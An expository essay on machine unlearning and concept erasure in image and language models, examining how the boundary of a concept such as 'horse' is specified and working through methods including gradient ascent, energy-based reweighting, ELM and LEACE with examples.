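# What counts as a single concept when a model is asked to forget it

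## Removing a concept from a trained model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge or ability. Researchers call the task concept erasure when the target is a concept, such as an artist's style or a kind of object, rather than a list of particular training examples. The demand for it comes from concerns about privacy, copyright and safety. Developers train image and text generators on enormous collections of web material. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that such collections are difficult to filter exhaustively. Trained models can therefore reproduce protected styles, recognisable people and explicit pictures, which developers then try to remove.

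A request to make an image generator forget horses leaves some cases undecided. Mares are horses by definition, so presumably they go too, while donkeys should stay. Other cases are less clear. A mule is half horse and half donkey, a carousel horse is painted wood, and a picture of a jockey carrying an empty saddle contains no horse, though most viewers would expect one nearby. Whoever carries out the request has to decide what to do in these cases or accept whatever the method happens to remove.

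Researchers testing the removal of the same word, "horse", have drawn the concept's boundaries differently. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) used thirteen methods to erase "horse" and other targets from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. The neighbouring concepts that a good method should leave alone included pony, donkey, zebra and mule, but also mare, stallion and foal, so a method lost marks if it removed every horse. *MidSteer* (2026) also reports a test of erasing "horse", but measures side effects on motorcycles, cows, pigs, dogs and legislators. A method could also erase donkeys, mares and zebras without being penalised on that list.

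### How an image generator draws a horse

Methods for removing a concept from a neural network change either its parameters or its activations. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them, and after training they stay the same whatever the user types. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at some layer for a given input, so activations change with the prompt.

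A text-to-image diffusion model learns to generate pictures by learning to remove noise. During training, an encoder compresses each picture into a smaller array of numbers, and the training program adds random noise to that array. The network then predicts the added noise from the noisy array, the noise level and the picture's caption. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers, and cross-attention layers feed those numbers into the network. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the added noise. To generate a picture, the program starts with an array of pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise the network predicts (Wang and colleagues used 50 steps). A decoder then turns the cleaned array into an image.

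The word "horse" affects the picture only by changing the numbers that steer the denoising, and other words have similar effects. The procedure therefore contains no separate "horse" component to delete. Wang and colleagues gave the unmodified model prompts built from words associated with a target but without its name (jockey, saddle and racetrack for horses). A classifier found the unnamed target in about 59 percent of the pictures on average across five targets, though the rate varied widely between targets.

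After the milder methods erased "horse", the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack" could still produce one, a reappearance of the target called leakage. The harshest methods largely prevented leakage but made the model worse at generating donkeys and zebras. This is collateral damage, the loss of abilities the model should have kept. Both problems can affect unexpected concepts. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "car" left "red car" available, while erasing "red car" harmed "red bus".

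Whether a removal counts as a success or as leakage depends on where the concept's boundary is drawn. If a model can still produce a carousel horse after "horse" has been removed, that is leakage if the goal was to remove every horse shape, but a success if the goal was to remove only the animal.

### Four ways to carry out the request

Developers usually specify the concept to an algorithm with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. For horses, the forget set might be a few hundred photographs or a few dozen prompts, and the retain set could contain anything from similar animals, such as donkeys, to unrelated subjects, such as legislators. The concept's extension, meaning everything that falls under it, is far larger than any forget set. Some items, perhaps including carousel horses, will be in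 neither set, and whether the model forgets them depends on how the change happens to generalize.

The most direct operation runs training backwards. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on an example. Ordinary training lowers it, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Because this can take too much else with it, developers sometimes add a term that protects the retain set, as *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) explains. A paper about memory chips, *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026), gives the combined objective in its plainest form:

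minimise: −(average loss on the forget set) + λ × (average loss on the retain set)

The number λ fixes how much retention counts against forgetting. No value of λ settles where a mule belongs.

Other methods steer activations away from their usual values. In representation misdirection, the subject of *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), developers retrain a language model until text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed vector, typically a random one. Later layers then lack the information needed to answer. A second, separately weighted loss term protects performance on the retain set. *ActErase* (2026) replaces activations inside an image generator without retraining it.

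Projection relies on a stronger assumption, that the concept lies along an identifiable direction in activation space. If h is an activation and u is a unit vector for "horse", the edit replaces h with h − (h·u)u, which sets the horse component to zero and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. If the concept takes up several directions, the developer removes all of them in the same way.

*Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) applies the idea to object classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, including horses. The erased classes largely disappeared and the others survived. This suggests that erasing horses can leave dissimilar things such as trucks and frogs intact. But the most similar of the other nine classes is deer, so the test doesn't show whether erasing horses would also erase donkeys.

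Developers filter by leaving material out before training. There is no trained model to change at that point, but filtering serves the same ends. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained language models on text without certain documents about dangerous biology. A blocklist alone discarded 9.36 percent of the documents in the final phase of training. When a classifier rechecked the documents the blocklist had caught, the share fell to 4.96 percent, so nearly half of them were kept even though the topic to be removed was the same.

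A finer filter can reduce the harm from such choices. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical ability by filtering tokens (words or fragments of words) instead of whole documents. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability by the same amount with less harm to other abilities. Their largest filtered models were roughly as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. They also found that filtering can still work when some tokens are mislabelled, if the training run is large enough. This helps with borderline cases, which labellers are most likely to get wrong.

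### Deleting files and deleting Spiderman

Filtering training data differs in kind from the other three operations. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing training data's influence from suppressing content in a model's outputs. Removal, in the paper's strict sense, means training a new model without the unwanted items, or using a less compute-intensive procedure with a comparable guarantee. Raising the loss, steering activations and projecting out directions all start from a model that has already learned from the data, so they count as suppression, as do output filters, which leave the model unchanged. Such methods make unwanted outputs less likely but guarantee nothing. Most unlearning methods for generative AI are of this kind, and *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues against calling them unlearning.

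The two goals also suit different kinds of information. Observed information is whatever the training data explicitly contain, such as the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", or just the number inside it. Latent information does not appear in the data, but a trained model can produce it. If one document places Carlos at Susan's house on Thursday and another places Susan's home in Philadelphia, the model may output that Carlos was in Philadelphia on Thursday. Higher-order concepts are combinations of the other two that work as coherent abstractions or skills. The paper's examples include "Spiderman", basketball, Cubism, justice and mathematical reasoning, and "horse" would also fit. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that the line between latent information and a higher-order concept is somewhat arbitrary, and they do not draw it.

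Removal suits observed information because a training dataset, unlike a trained model, behaves like a database in which each file is either present or absent. If a developer removes one photograph and retrains from scratch, that photograph cannot have influenced the new parameters. The instruction to remove it is clear, even though retraining may be prohibitively expensive and chance in training makes two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes exact deletion of this kind in language models with billions of parameters, and treats the model's behaviour afterwards as a separate question.

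A request to remove Spiderman from a model doesn't specify which training files to remove. A developer could start with every copyrighted image of the character they can find, but the model could still learn the suit from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. The developer could go further and discard comic books and all images containing spiders, the colours red and blue, or the human figure. That might well stop the model from drawing Spiderman, but it would also remove much that nobody had asked to remove. Bogen and colleagues call choosing a point between these extremes difficult, if not arbitrary. Until someone chooses one, the comparison with a retrained model is undefined, because nobody has specified which files to leave out of the retraining.

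One practical danger is stopping too early, when the targeted files are gone but the model can still produce the concept. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produces a recognisable Mickey. One model and one character can't show how often this happens, but they do show that removing the files doesn't guarantee removing the concept.

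The prompt can also supply the missing information. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records but with those of many similar people. A user who types in the patient's address and age may still get a correct guess about the patient's health, which deleting that patient's files could not have prevented.

An output filter that suppresses Spiderman has to detect him, so the system as a whole still contains the concept. The filter also needs a rule for what counts as Spiderman. In American copyright law the relevant standard is "substantial similarity", which courts judge case by case and nobody has reduced to a formula. A technique that blocks copies of one picture of Mickey Mouse may miss another picture of him, while one broad enough to catch every close likeness might also have to block other cartoon mice.

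Deciding what to remove is difficult even when the concept is as definite as a particular person. If she asks a company to delete images of her, someone must still decide whether to include family photographs and a street scene in which she walks past in the background.

An engineer might argue that a developer can simply adopt a reasonable rule for what counts as the concept, since most words have fuzzy edges and people use them without trouble. Wang and colleagues do this. Their mathematical argument about the drawbacks of erasure holds for any fixed detector that decides whether a picture shows the concept. For their experiments, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to assign each picture one of 65 labels. "Horse" and "mare" are separate labels, so a model that answered every request for a horse with a picture labelled "mare" would be scored as having completely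 forgotten horses.

This rule is defensible for an experiment because it is explicit and anyone can repeat it, but it is probably not what someone who asked a model to forget horses would have meant. The difference matters little for horses, but it could determine whether removing a dangerous skill that draws on ordinary school chemistry was worth doing.

Removing a concept requires a boundary between what the model should forget and what it should keep. The person making the request may have supplied only a word. The forget and retain sets supply examples with gaps between them, and a classifier fills the gaps by a rule that the requester may never have seen. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists the specification of target boundaries among the open problems. The trained model itself might also supply the boundary. If training has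 produced a separate internal structure for "horse", a developer could try to find that structure and remove it. Experiments are needed to determine whether such structures exist and whether their boundaries fall where people would have put them.

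## Ways to say what is to be forgotten

Before searching a model for the structure that encodes "horse", we need a test for what counts as a horse. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether ordinary concepts provide such a test.

A concept has a crisp boundary if every item falls either inside or outside it. On the classical view, a definition draws that boundary by listing conditions that every member must meet and that together are enough for membership. For example, a figure is a triangle if and only if it is closed and has three straight sides.

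Most everyday words are hard to define this way. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1975) asked people to rate how well items represented a category, and they broadly agreed that robins are better examples of birds than penguins are. Rosch took this as evidence that people organise categories around their clearest cases, or prototypes. Such ratings don't show that the category has a blurred boundary, because a penguin is an unusual bird but still fully a bird.

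Better evidence comes from borderline cases, items that informed people classify differently or that belong to a concept only to a degree. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked 30 people yes-or-no questions about category membership and repeated the questions about a month later. People agreed about clear members and clear non-members, but they split 16 to 14 on whether a stroke is a disease, and 11 changed their answer the second time.

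If membership comes in degrees, a number between 0 and 1 can represent it. A mare might score 1 as a horse, a mule 0.5 and a truck 0. Somebody still has to choose these numbers, and people who contradict their own earlier answers are not a stable source for them.

### What a complete request contains

Feng and colleagues propose defining a request to forget as a target event, which has three parts. The query scope is the set of prompts for which the target must not appear in the output, including paraphrases and indirect prompts. The preservation scope is the set of prompts for which the model should behave as before. The presence criterion is a function h(x, y) that scores, from 0 to 1, how much the output y shows the target given the prompt x.

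With these parts in place, forgetting becomes a quantity to minimise:

target risk = average of h(x, y) over prompts x in the query scope and the outputs y that the model generates

The survey's stricter version measures risk as the worst average over the permitted rewordings of the prompts. A good method keeps that risk below a chosen limit while changing the model's outputs as little as possible across the preservation scope, where changes to neighbours of the target count more.

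How to write h depends on the kind of target. If a model has memorised a private sentence, h can measure how closely an output matches that sentence. A concept has no finite list of members to match against. Feng and colleagues recommend treating h as a graded signal for concepts and styles because these are often ambiguous.

A criterion that is too narrow misses some of the target. If h responded only to brown horses seen from the side, a model could reach a risk of zero and still draw white horses from the front. If h responded to every hoofed animal, each donkey would count as a failure, and a method that minimised the risk would remove donkeys too. Checking the preservation scope would not reveal this mistake if the developer had left donkeys out of it. When h is used only for testing, these errors distort the score but do not change the model.

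Researchers specify what a model should forget in at least five ways: with a name, a set of examples, a binary classifier, a graded score, or the probabilities of the model they are editing.

### A name

The shortest specification is a word, and the target is everything the word applies to. A word alone gives a training procedure almost nothing to train on, so it has to be expanded. For *TILDE*, a method for removing concepts from image generators, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 varied prompts for each concept.

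Expansion can go wrong when a name has several meanings. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the side effects of unlearning in language models, uses topic names to retrieve related Wikipedia articles. For Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, the nearest article is about an album called *Agent Orange*. A food dye comes second, and Rainbow Herbicides, the family of chemicals that includes Agent Orange, comes third. Blood oranges and the colour orange are also in the first seven. The benchmark uses this ranking to measure distance from a target, not to define it, but a developer who took the nearest matches as the concept would erase the album before the related herbicides.

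### A set of examples

A developer can instead supply examples and treat whatever they exemplify as the target. The target is unambiguous if the examples are complete, as they are in class unlearning, where the target is defined by a label. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) defines the forget set in class unlearning as every training example with a given label, and the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on any of them.

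Real requests may include examples of only part of the target. Photographs of a boy and a girl could stand for boys and girls, for children, or for people in general. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when the examples, the target and the model's own labels don't match, and proposed a method for such cases, TARF. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

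The researchers used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, which are also sorted into 20 groups of five classes each. The group "people" consists of babies, boys, girls, men and women. In every test, the forget set contained the pictures of boys and girls. The researchers varied whether the classifier had learned the 100 classes or only the 20 groups, and whether the intended target was boys and girls or all people. For comparison, they retrained a classifier from scratch without the target.

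The figures below, from the 2024 version, give each classifier's percentage accuracy on pictures of the intended target. Fine-tuning here means further training on everything outside the forget set.

| Labels the model learned | Intended target | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | TARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | boys and girls | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 100 classes | people | 0 | 58.6 | 22.1 | 0.3 |
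| 20 groups | boys and girls | 88.2 | 95.5 | 8.1 | 84.8 |
| 20 groups | people | 0 | 90.8 | 7.0 | 0 |

The 88.2 percent in the third row is the correct result rather than a failure to forget, because a model trained on men, women and babies, but never on boys or girls, still labels most boys and girls as "people". Gradient ascent removes far too much, pushing accuracy down to 8.1 percent.

The last two rows start from the same kind of classifier and the same examples, and differ only in which concept the requester meant. This reverses the ranking of the two older methods, fine-tuning and gradient ascent, so a developer could not have known which method to use by inspecting the forget set. Zhu and colleagues averaged each method's distance from the retrained model over four measures. When the target was boys and girls, fine-tuning was 6.3 points away and gradient ascent 39.2. When it was people,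 fine-tuning was 43.3 points away and gradient ascent 2.8.

TARF uses the model to look for the missing part of the target. It first applies gradient ascent to the supplied examples and records which other classes lose accuracy. Classes whose pictures produce activations close to those of the examples tend to lose the most, so TARF adds the most affected classes to the target. It then trains on the remaining classes while gradually reducing the gradient ascent, and finishes with ordinary training on the classes to keep.

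This works well in the table, but when the target is broader than the model's classes, the researchers give TARF the number of further classes that belong to it. A real requester may not know that number. Some of the official groups were also hard to recover from two of their classes. Zhu and colleagues mention "aquatic mammals" and "fish", which are not clearly separable by their content.

Someone also has to define the groups. CIFAR-10 has no official groups, so the researchers paired its ten classes by their own judgement of similarity. Their "vehicle" group contains only automobiles and trucks. They paired aeroplanes with birds, and ships with horses.

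### A binary classifier

A binary classifier gives the target a sharp boundary because it labels every item as in or out. Rinberg and colleagues define a concept as the set of facts that such a classifier labels as belonging to it. They acknowledge that any work on concept erasure raises the questions of what a concept is and how to measure the distance between two concepts, but they "sidestep both" by leaving the answers to whoever uses the benchmark.

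That is reasonable for a measuring tool, because researchers can compare methods without first settling a philosophical dispute. But the definition has no content until someone supplies a classifier. In the benchmark, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, does much of the classifying by assigning a topic to each of 1,273 test questions related to biological weapons. For example, a question about how anthrax toxin is produced goes under *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax.

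Even a perfectly consistent yes-or-no classifier can have no good way to label facts that serve two purposes. Anthrax vaccines work by preparing the immune system for a component of the toxin, so some facts about the toxin belong to vaccine research as much as to weapons. If the classifier includes these facts under "anthrax weapons", the target covers part of vaccine research. If it excludes them, the model keeps facts that the requester may have wanted removed.

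### A graded score

A graded score measures how strongly an output shows the target, so a method can partly remove borderline cases. George and colleagues use such a score to specify the whole range of pictures that an image generator should produce after unlearning.

Let p(x | y) be the probability that the original generator produces picture x for prompt y. The researchers assign each picture a "forget energy" E(x), which is zero if the picture shows no sign of the target and rises with the strength of the evidence. They then look for the generator that differs least from the original while keeping the average energy below a chosen limit. (They measure the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions.) The problem has an exact solution:

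p*(x | y) = p(x | y) × exp(−βE(x)) / Z(y)

The number β is larger when the limit is stricter, and Z(y) rescales the probabilities for each prompt so that they add up to one. Pictures with zero energy keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

Suppose the prompt "a field in summer" originally gives horses 40 percent of the time, cows 30 percent, donkeys 20 percent and no animals 10 percent. If horses have a very high energy and everything else has none, the prompt now gives about 50 percent cows, 33 percent donkeys and 17 percent empty fields. If donkeys look enough like horses that the energy halves their weight, it gives 60 percent cows, 20 percent donkeys and 20 percent empty fields. Donkeys then appear as often as they did originally, while cows and empty fields appear twice as often.

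To calculate the energy, George and colleagues average a picture's CLIP similarity to one or more short descriptions, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and call the result s. Then:

- E(x) = 0 if s is at or below a threshold τ
- E(x) = λ × (exp(α(s − τ)) − 1) if s is above τ

Here α controls how steeply the penalty rises and λ controls its overall size. The threshold reintroduces a sharp cutoff into a graded measure, since every picture that scores below τ counts as entirely free of Pikachu.

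The threshold τ is needed to limit the damage to other concepts. With τ at 0.22, the edited generator avoided Pikachu in 99 percent of cases, and accuracy was 76 percent on related concepts and 88 percent on general ones. Without a threshold, it avoided Pikachu in 100 percent of cases, but accuracy fell to 8 percent on related concepts and 49 percent on general ones. CLIP gives even unrelated pictures a slight similarity to Pikachu, so a score with no threshold penalises them all. With a much higher τ, the generator produced Pikachu again.

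The training method also has to follow the proportions in the formula. George and colleagues adapted a GFlowNet, which trains a model to produce outcomes in proportion to given weights. When they instead rewarded the generator only for avoiding Pikachu, it still forgot the character, but general accuracy dropped to 33 percent as the generator began to produce a narrow range of safe pictures.

Those accuracy figures come from a second test of whether a concept is present. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts both pictures and text, yes-or-no questions about each image. Training therefore used CLIP's boundary for "Pikachu", while evaluation used Qwen's. The two probably agree closely for a cartoon character with a distinctive look. George and colleagues expect CLIP to be less adequate for ambiguous concepts and for those that combine many elements. They also found it harder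 to preserve concepts related to ordinary objects. Averaged over apple, banana, golf ball and cat, forgetting succeeded 97 percent of the time, while accuracy on related concepts was 72 percent.

### The model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to any passage of text, so a developer can use the model as a classifier of its own knowledge. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called ELM that is based on this idea.

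ELM compares how probable a passage is after two different introductions. One attributes the text to an expert, for instance "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons", and the other attributes it to a novice. If the passage is much more probable after the first introduction, then by Bayes' rule the model's probabilities treat it as a sign of expertise. ELM applies the comparison to each possible next token:

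new probability ∝ original probability × (probability after the novice introduction / probability after the expert introduction)^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the edit. With η = 1, a token with a probability of 4 percent after the expert introduction and 1 percent after the novice one keeps a quarter of its original weight. A token equally probable after both keeps its full weight. The researchers then train a small set of additional parameters in the early layers so that the model produces the new probabilities without any introduction.

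This means the developer doesn't have to build an external classifier, but people still make some of the choices that specify what to forget. For dangerous biology, Gandikota and colleagues applied the formula to 5,000 passages from an existing forget set. They also needed a retain set, on which they trained the model to keep its original probabilities.

The method is effective at removing test performance. It reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 64.4 to 29.7 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 56.6 percent.

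However, the formula detects expertise rather than subject matter. It doesn't mark a beginner's confused remarks about biological weapons for removal, even though they are on the topic, while an off-topic technical passage about vaccines could be given less weight because it resembles an expert's writing. The ratio would also change depending on whether the wording is "specialist", "expert" or "someone who has read about", and there is no independent standard for choosing among them.

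Gandikota and colleagues found that larger models wrote fluently about erased topics without the extra training that smaller ones needed. They suggest that larger models have more precise internal classifiers, but fluency is weak evidence for this, because a model can write coherent sentences wherever the boundary of the erased concept falls.

### Five versions of "horse"

The five specifications pick out different things when applied to horses. The table gives the expected result for one plausible version of each. The classifier version uses the 65 labels of Wang and colleagues, which list mares separately from horses.

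| Specification | Mare | Mule | Carousel horse | Clothes horse (a drying rack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name: the prompt contains "horse" | out | out | in | in |
| Examples: photographs of live horses | in | unclear | unclear | out |
| Classifier: the best match among 65 labels is "horse" | out | probably out | probably in | probably out |
| Score: CLIP similarity to "horse" is above a threshold | probably in | depends on the threshold | probably in | probably out |
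| Model's probabilities: the text suggests an expert on horses | probably in | probably in | probably out | out |

Only the last row concerns text. An expert on horses could well write about breeding mules, since a mule's mother is usually a mare, but would have less to say about painting a carousel. The same specification would barely affect the sentence "horses have four legs", because a novice knows that too.

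Developers often combine these specifications, and each added step can again change what counts as part of the concept. TILDE starts from a name, expands it into prompts and scores the pictures against a threshold. ELM needs a name for its introductions and a set of passages to apply them to.

McCloskey and Glucksberg would have predicted some of the disagreement in the table, since a mule is a borderline case and perhaps a carousel horse is too. But a mare is a horse by definition, and two of the five specifications still exclude mares. Even a concept with a sharp boundary can therefore lose that boundary when a developer translates it into something a training procedure can use.

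## Concepts defined by a label: linear erasure

A developer can define a concept as the labels attached to a set of activations. A mule is then no longer a borderline case, because someone has labeled it "horse" or "not a horse". This fixed definition lets researchers prove that an edit has removed the concept, though only in a limited sense of "removed".

### When a label becomes unreadable

A linear predictor multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Activations linearly guard a label if no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best predictor that always gives the same answer. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) requires this to hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the log loss used to train most classifiers.

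They proved that this property, linear guardedness, holds exactly when the activations have zero covariance with the label. For a label z that is 1 for horses and 0 for everything else, the covariance with the i-th number in the activation is:

Cov(xᵢ, z) = P(horse) × (average xᵢ over horses − average xᵢ over all pictures)

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when horses and non-horses have the same average activation.

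If the horse and non-horse pictures have the same average activation and the loss is convex, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. A linear predictor's average output over each group equals its output at that group's average activation, so the two groups have the same average output. Because the loss is convex, replacing each group's predictions with their average never increases the average loss, and this replacement gives every picture the same prediction.

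Conversely, suppose the averages differ. Adding a small weight to the best constant predictor, along the direction in which they differ, lowers the log loss, so the constant is not the best linear predictor.

### The smallest edit that works

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves linear guardedness while changing the activations as little as possible. Let x be an activation, shifted so that the average is zero. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and g their covariance with the label. The derivation has five steps:

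1. A linear edit replaces x with Px for some matrix P. The covariance with the label changes from g to Pg, so the edit works exactly when Pg = 0.
2. Many matrices meet this condition, including the one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE uses the one with the smallest average squared distance between Px and x.
3. To find it, multiply the activations by W = Σ^(−1/2). This is called whitening, and it gives uncorrelated coordinates that each have a variance of one. The covariance with the label is now Wg.
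4. Project out the direction Wg. The remaining whitened coordinates are uncorrelated with the removed one, so no linear formula could use them to rebuild it.
5. Multiply by the inverse of W to return to the original coordinates.

For a single label, the result simplifies to:

r(x) = x − g × (gᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

The term gᵀΣ⁻¹x is the least-squares linear prediction of the horse label, so LEACE subtracts g from each activation in proportion to that prediction.

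As an example, take two-dimensional activations with covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and a label, coded +1 or −1, whose covariance with them is (1, 0). The inverse of the matrix is ⅓ × [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. Then:

- gᵀΣ⁻¹x = (2x₁ − x₂)/3
- gᵀΣ⁻¹g = 2/3
- their ratio is x₁ − x₂/2

Subtracting (x₁ − x₂/2) × (1, 0) from (x₁, x₂) leaves (x₂/2, x₂).

To check this, we can use the fact that P must send (1, 0) to zero, so the edited activation can depend only on x₂. The best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂ is (Cov(x₁, x₂) / Var(x₂)) x₂ = x₂/2.

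The ordinary projection described earlier, which sets the component along one direction to zero, gives (0, x₂). It also achieves linear guardedness, but its average squared change is 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. LEACE makes a smaller change because it keeps the part of x₁ that x₂ can predict.

This difference can matter a great deal in a large model. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while SAL raised it to 3.24. SAL is an older method that also guarantees linear guardedness but does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. Erasing a random subspace of the same size had no measurable effect. A researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relied on parts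 of speech.

The labels in that experiment came from spaCy, a program that tags words automatically. LEACE therefore erased "noun" as spaCy applies the label, including any mistakes spaCy makes.

### Two raters and twelve pictures

What LEACE removes can change if a different person labels the data. Suppose Ann and Ben each label twelve pictures as "horse" or "not a horse". They agree on ten. The other two are a carousel horse, which only Ann labels "horse", and a mule, which only Ben labels "horse". The activations below have exactly the covariances used in the example, with Ann's labels as the target.

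| Pictures | Activation | Ann | Ben | After LEACE on Ann's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 horses | (2, 1) | horse | horse | (0.5, 1) |
| 2 horses | (0, 0) | horse | horse | (0, 0) |
| 2 other animals | (0, 0) | not | not | (0, 0) |
| 3 other animals | (−2, −1) | not | not | (−0.5, −1) |
| 1 mule | (0, 3) | not | horse | (1.5, 3) |
| 1 carousel horse | (0, −3) | horse | not | (−1.5, −3) |

After the edit, the average activation is (0, 0) for both the six pictures Ann calls horses and the other six, so her version of the concept is linearly guarded.

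The edit changes the covariance between Ben's labels and the activations from (1, 1) to (1/2, 1). Because this is not zero, a linear predictor can still partly predict his labels. Before the edit, the best linear predictor explained two thirds of the variance in each rater's labels. Afterwards, it explains none of the variance in Ann's labels and half in Ben's. The rule "horse if x₂ is positive" still gives Ben's answer for all eight pictures whose activations are not (0, 0). No rule could have separated the other four even before the edit, because they include both horses and other animals with the same activation.

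So the guarantee covers a labelling rather than the word "horse". The developer and Ben could therefore both be telling the truth if they disagreed about whether LEACE had perfectly erased horses.

The example is extreme because the two disputed pictures have the largest values of x₂. With these covariances, two raters who each call half the pictures horses could agree on at most five cases in six. If the disputed pictures had activations near the average, erasing Ann's labels would also remove most of Ben's version, but the example shows that high agreement between raters does not guarantee this.

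LEACE can erase both raters' labels at once, because the method allows several label columns. In two dimensions this would leave nothing, since (1, 0) and (1, 1) span the whole plane. A real model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so erasing a second set of labels removes a relatively small share of them. In BERT, a small language model, erasing all 18 part-of-speech labels removed 17 dimensions. But a developer can only erase the sets of labels they have collected.

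The labels can also be graded, so a mule could score 0.5. Belrose and colleagues' guarantee then covers only predictors judged by squared error.

### Predictors that are not linear

Ann's labels can still be guessed better than chance after erasure. On the edited pictures, the rule "horse if x₂ is positive" matches her answer for six of the eight pictures with non-zero activations. Guessing the other four by coin toss would bring the total to about eight correct out of twelve, compared with six for always giving the same answer.

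This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses. Turning a linear score into a yes or no is a nonlinear step. The three horses at x₂ = 1 and the carousel horse at x₂ = −3 cancel exactly in the average activation, but accuracy counts each picture equally.

A slightly more complicated rule recovers Ann's label for all eight pictures. It labels a picture "horse" if x₂ is between 0 and 2 or below −2, and "not a horse" if x₂ is between −2 and 0 or above 2. LEACE made her labels harder to use but did not remove them from the activations.

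Real image models behave similarly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to activations from four image models for CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling. They then trained attackers to recover the erased attribute and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen face with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

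On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear predictor scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, because covariances estimated from one sample never exactly match those of other data. Small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless a developer knows in detail how the data arose, it is intractable to find an edit that stops every possible predictor from recovering a label while leaving the rest of the activation intact. In the worst case, activations could encode the label as a cipher encodes a message, and erasing it would be at least as hard as breaking the cipher. Ordinary models may or may not encode any concept this way.

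### Classifiers built on top of the edit

Developers often erase a concept from activations and then train another classifier on them for a different task. For example, they might remove gender from the activations for short biographies and then predict each person's profession. If the second classifier is also linear, it seems unable to reintroduce gender.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) showed when this reasoning fails. A log-linear classifier computes a linear score for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities. A concept is log-linearly guarded if no such classifier can predict it from the activations noticeably better than by using the overall proportions of the labels.

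Ravfogel and colleagues proved that when the useful task has only two possible answers, its predictions cannot leak the concept. The proof assumes that the activations are guarded against classifiers whose confidence has been rounded to one of two values. LEACE alone doesn't ensure this, and the rule "horse if x₂ is positive" was a counterexample in Ann's case.

The proof fails when a classifier can give more than two answers. For example, activations might form four clusters, one in each quarter of a plane, with the label "yes" in the top right and bottom left and "no" in the other two. If the clusters are equal-sized and symmetrical, the "yes" and "no" averages coincide, so no linear predictor can tell the two labels apart. But a classifier with four answers can identify which quarter an activation is in, and the quarter determines the label.

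The researchers looked for such classifiers on real data. They used RLACE, an earlier linear method, to erase gender from BERT's activations for a collection of biographies. They then trained log-linear classifiers to reveal gender through their answers. Four to eight possible answers were enough to recover gender perfectly.

These classifiers were built to leak gender, and their answers did not correspond to professions. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish between the professions in each of 15 pairs, the answers revealed much less about gender. Accidental leakage may therefore be rare. But the final layer of a language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so an erased concept could still appear in the text even though that layer is linear.

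### Labels that overlap with something useful

Even an exact label can be correlated with information that the developer wants to keep. For example, many photographs of horses are taken outdoors, so the average horse activation includes some information about the scenery. Equalising the averages can therefore remove part of "outdoors" too.

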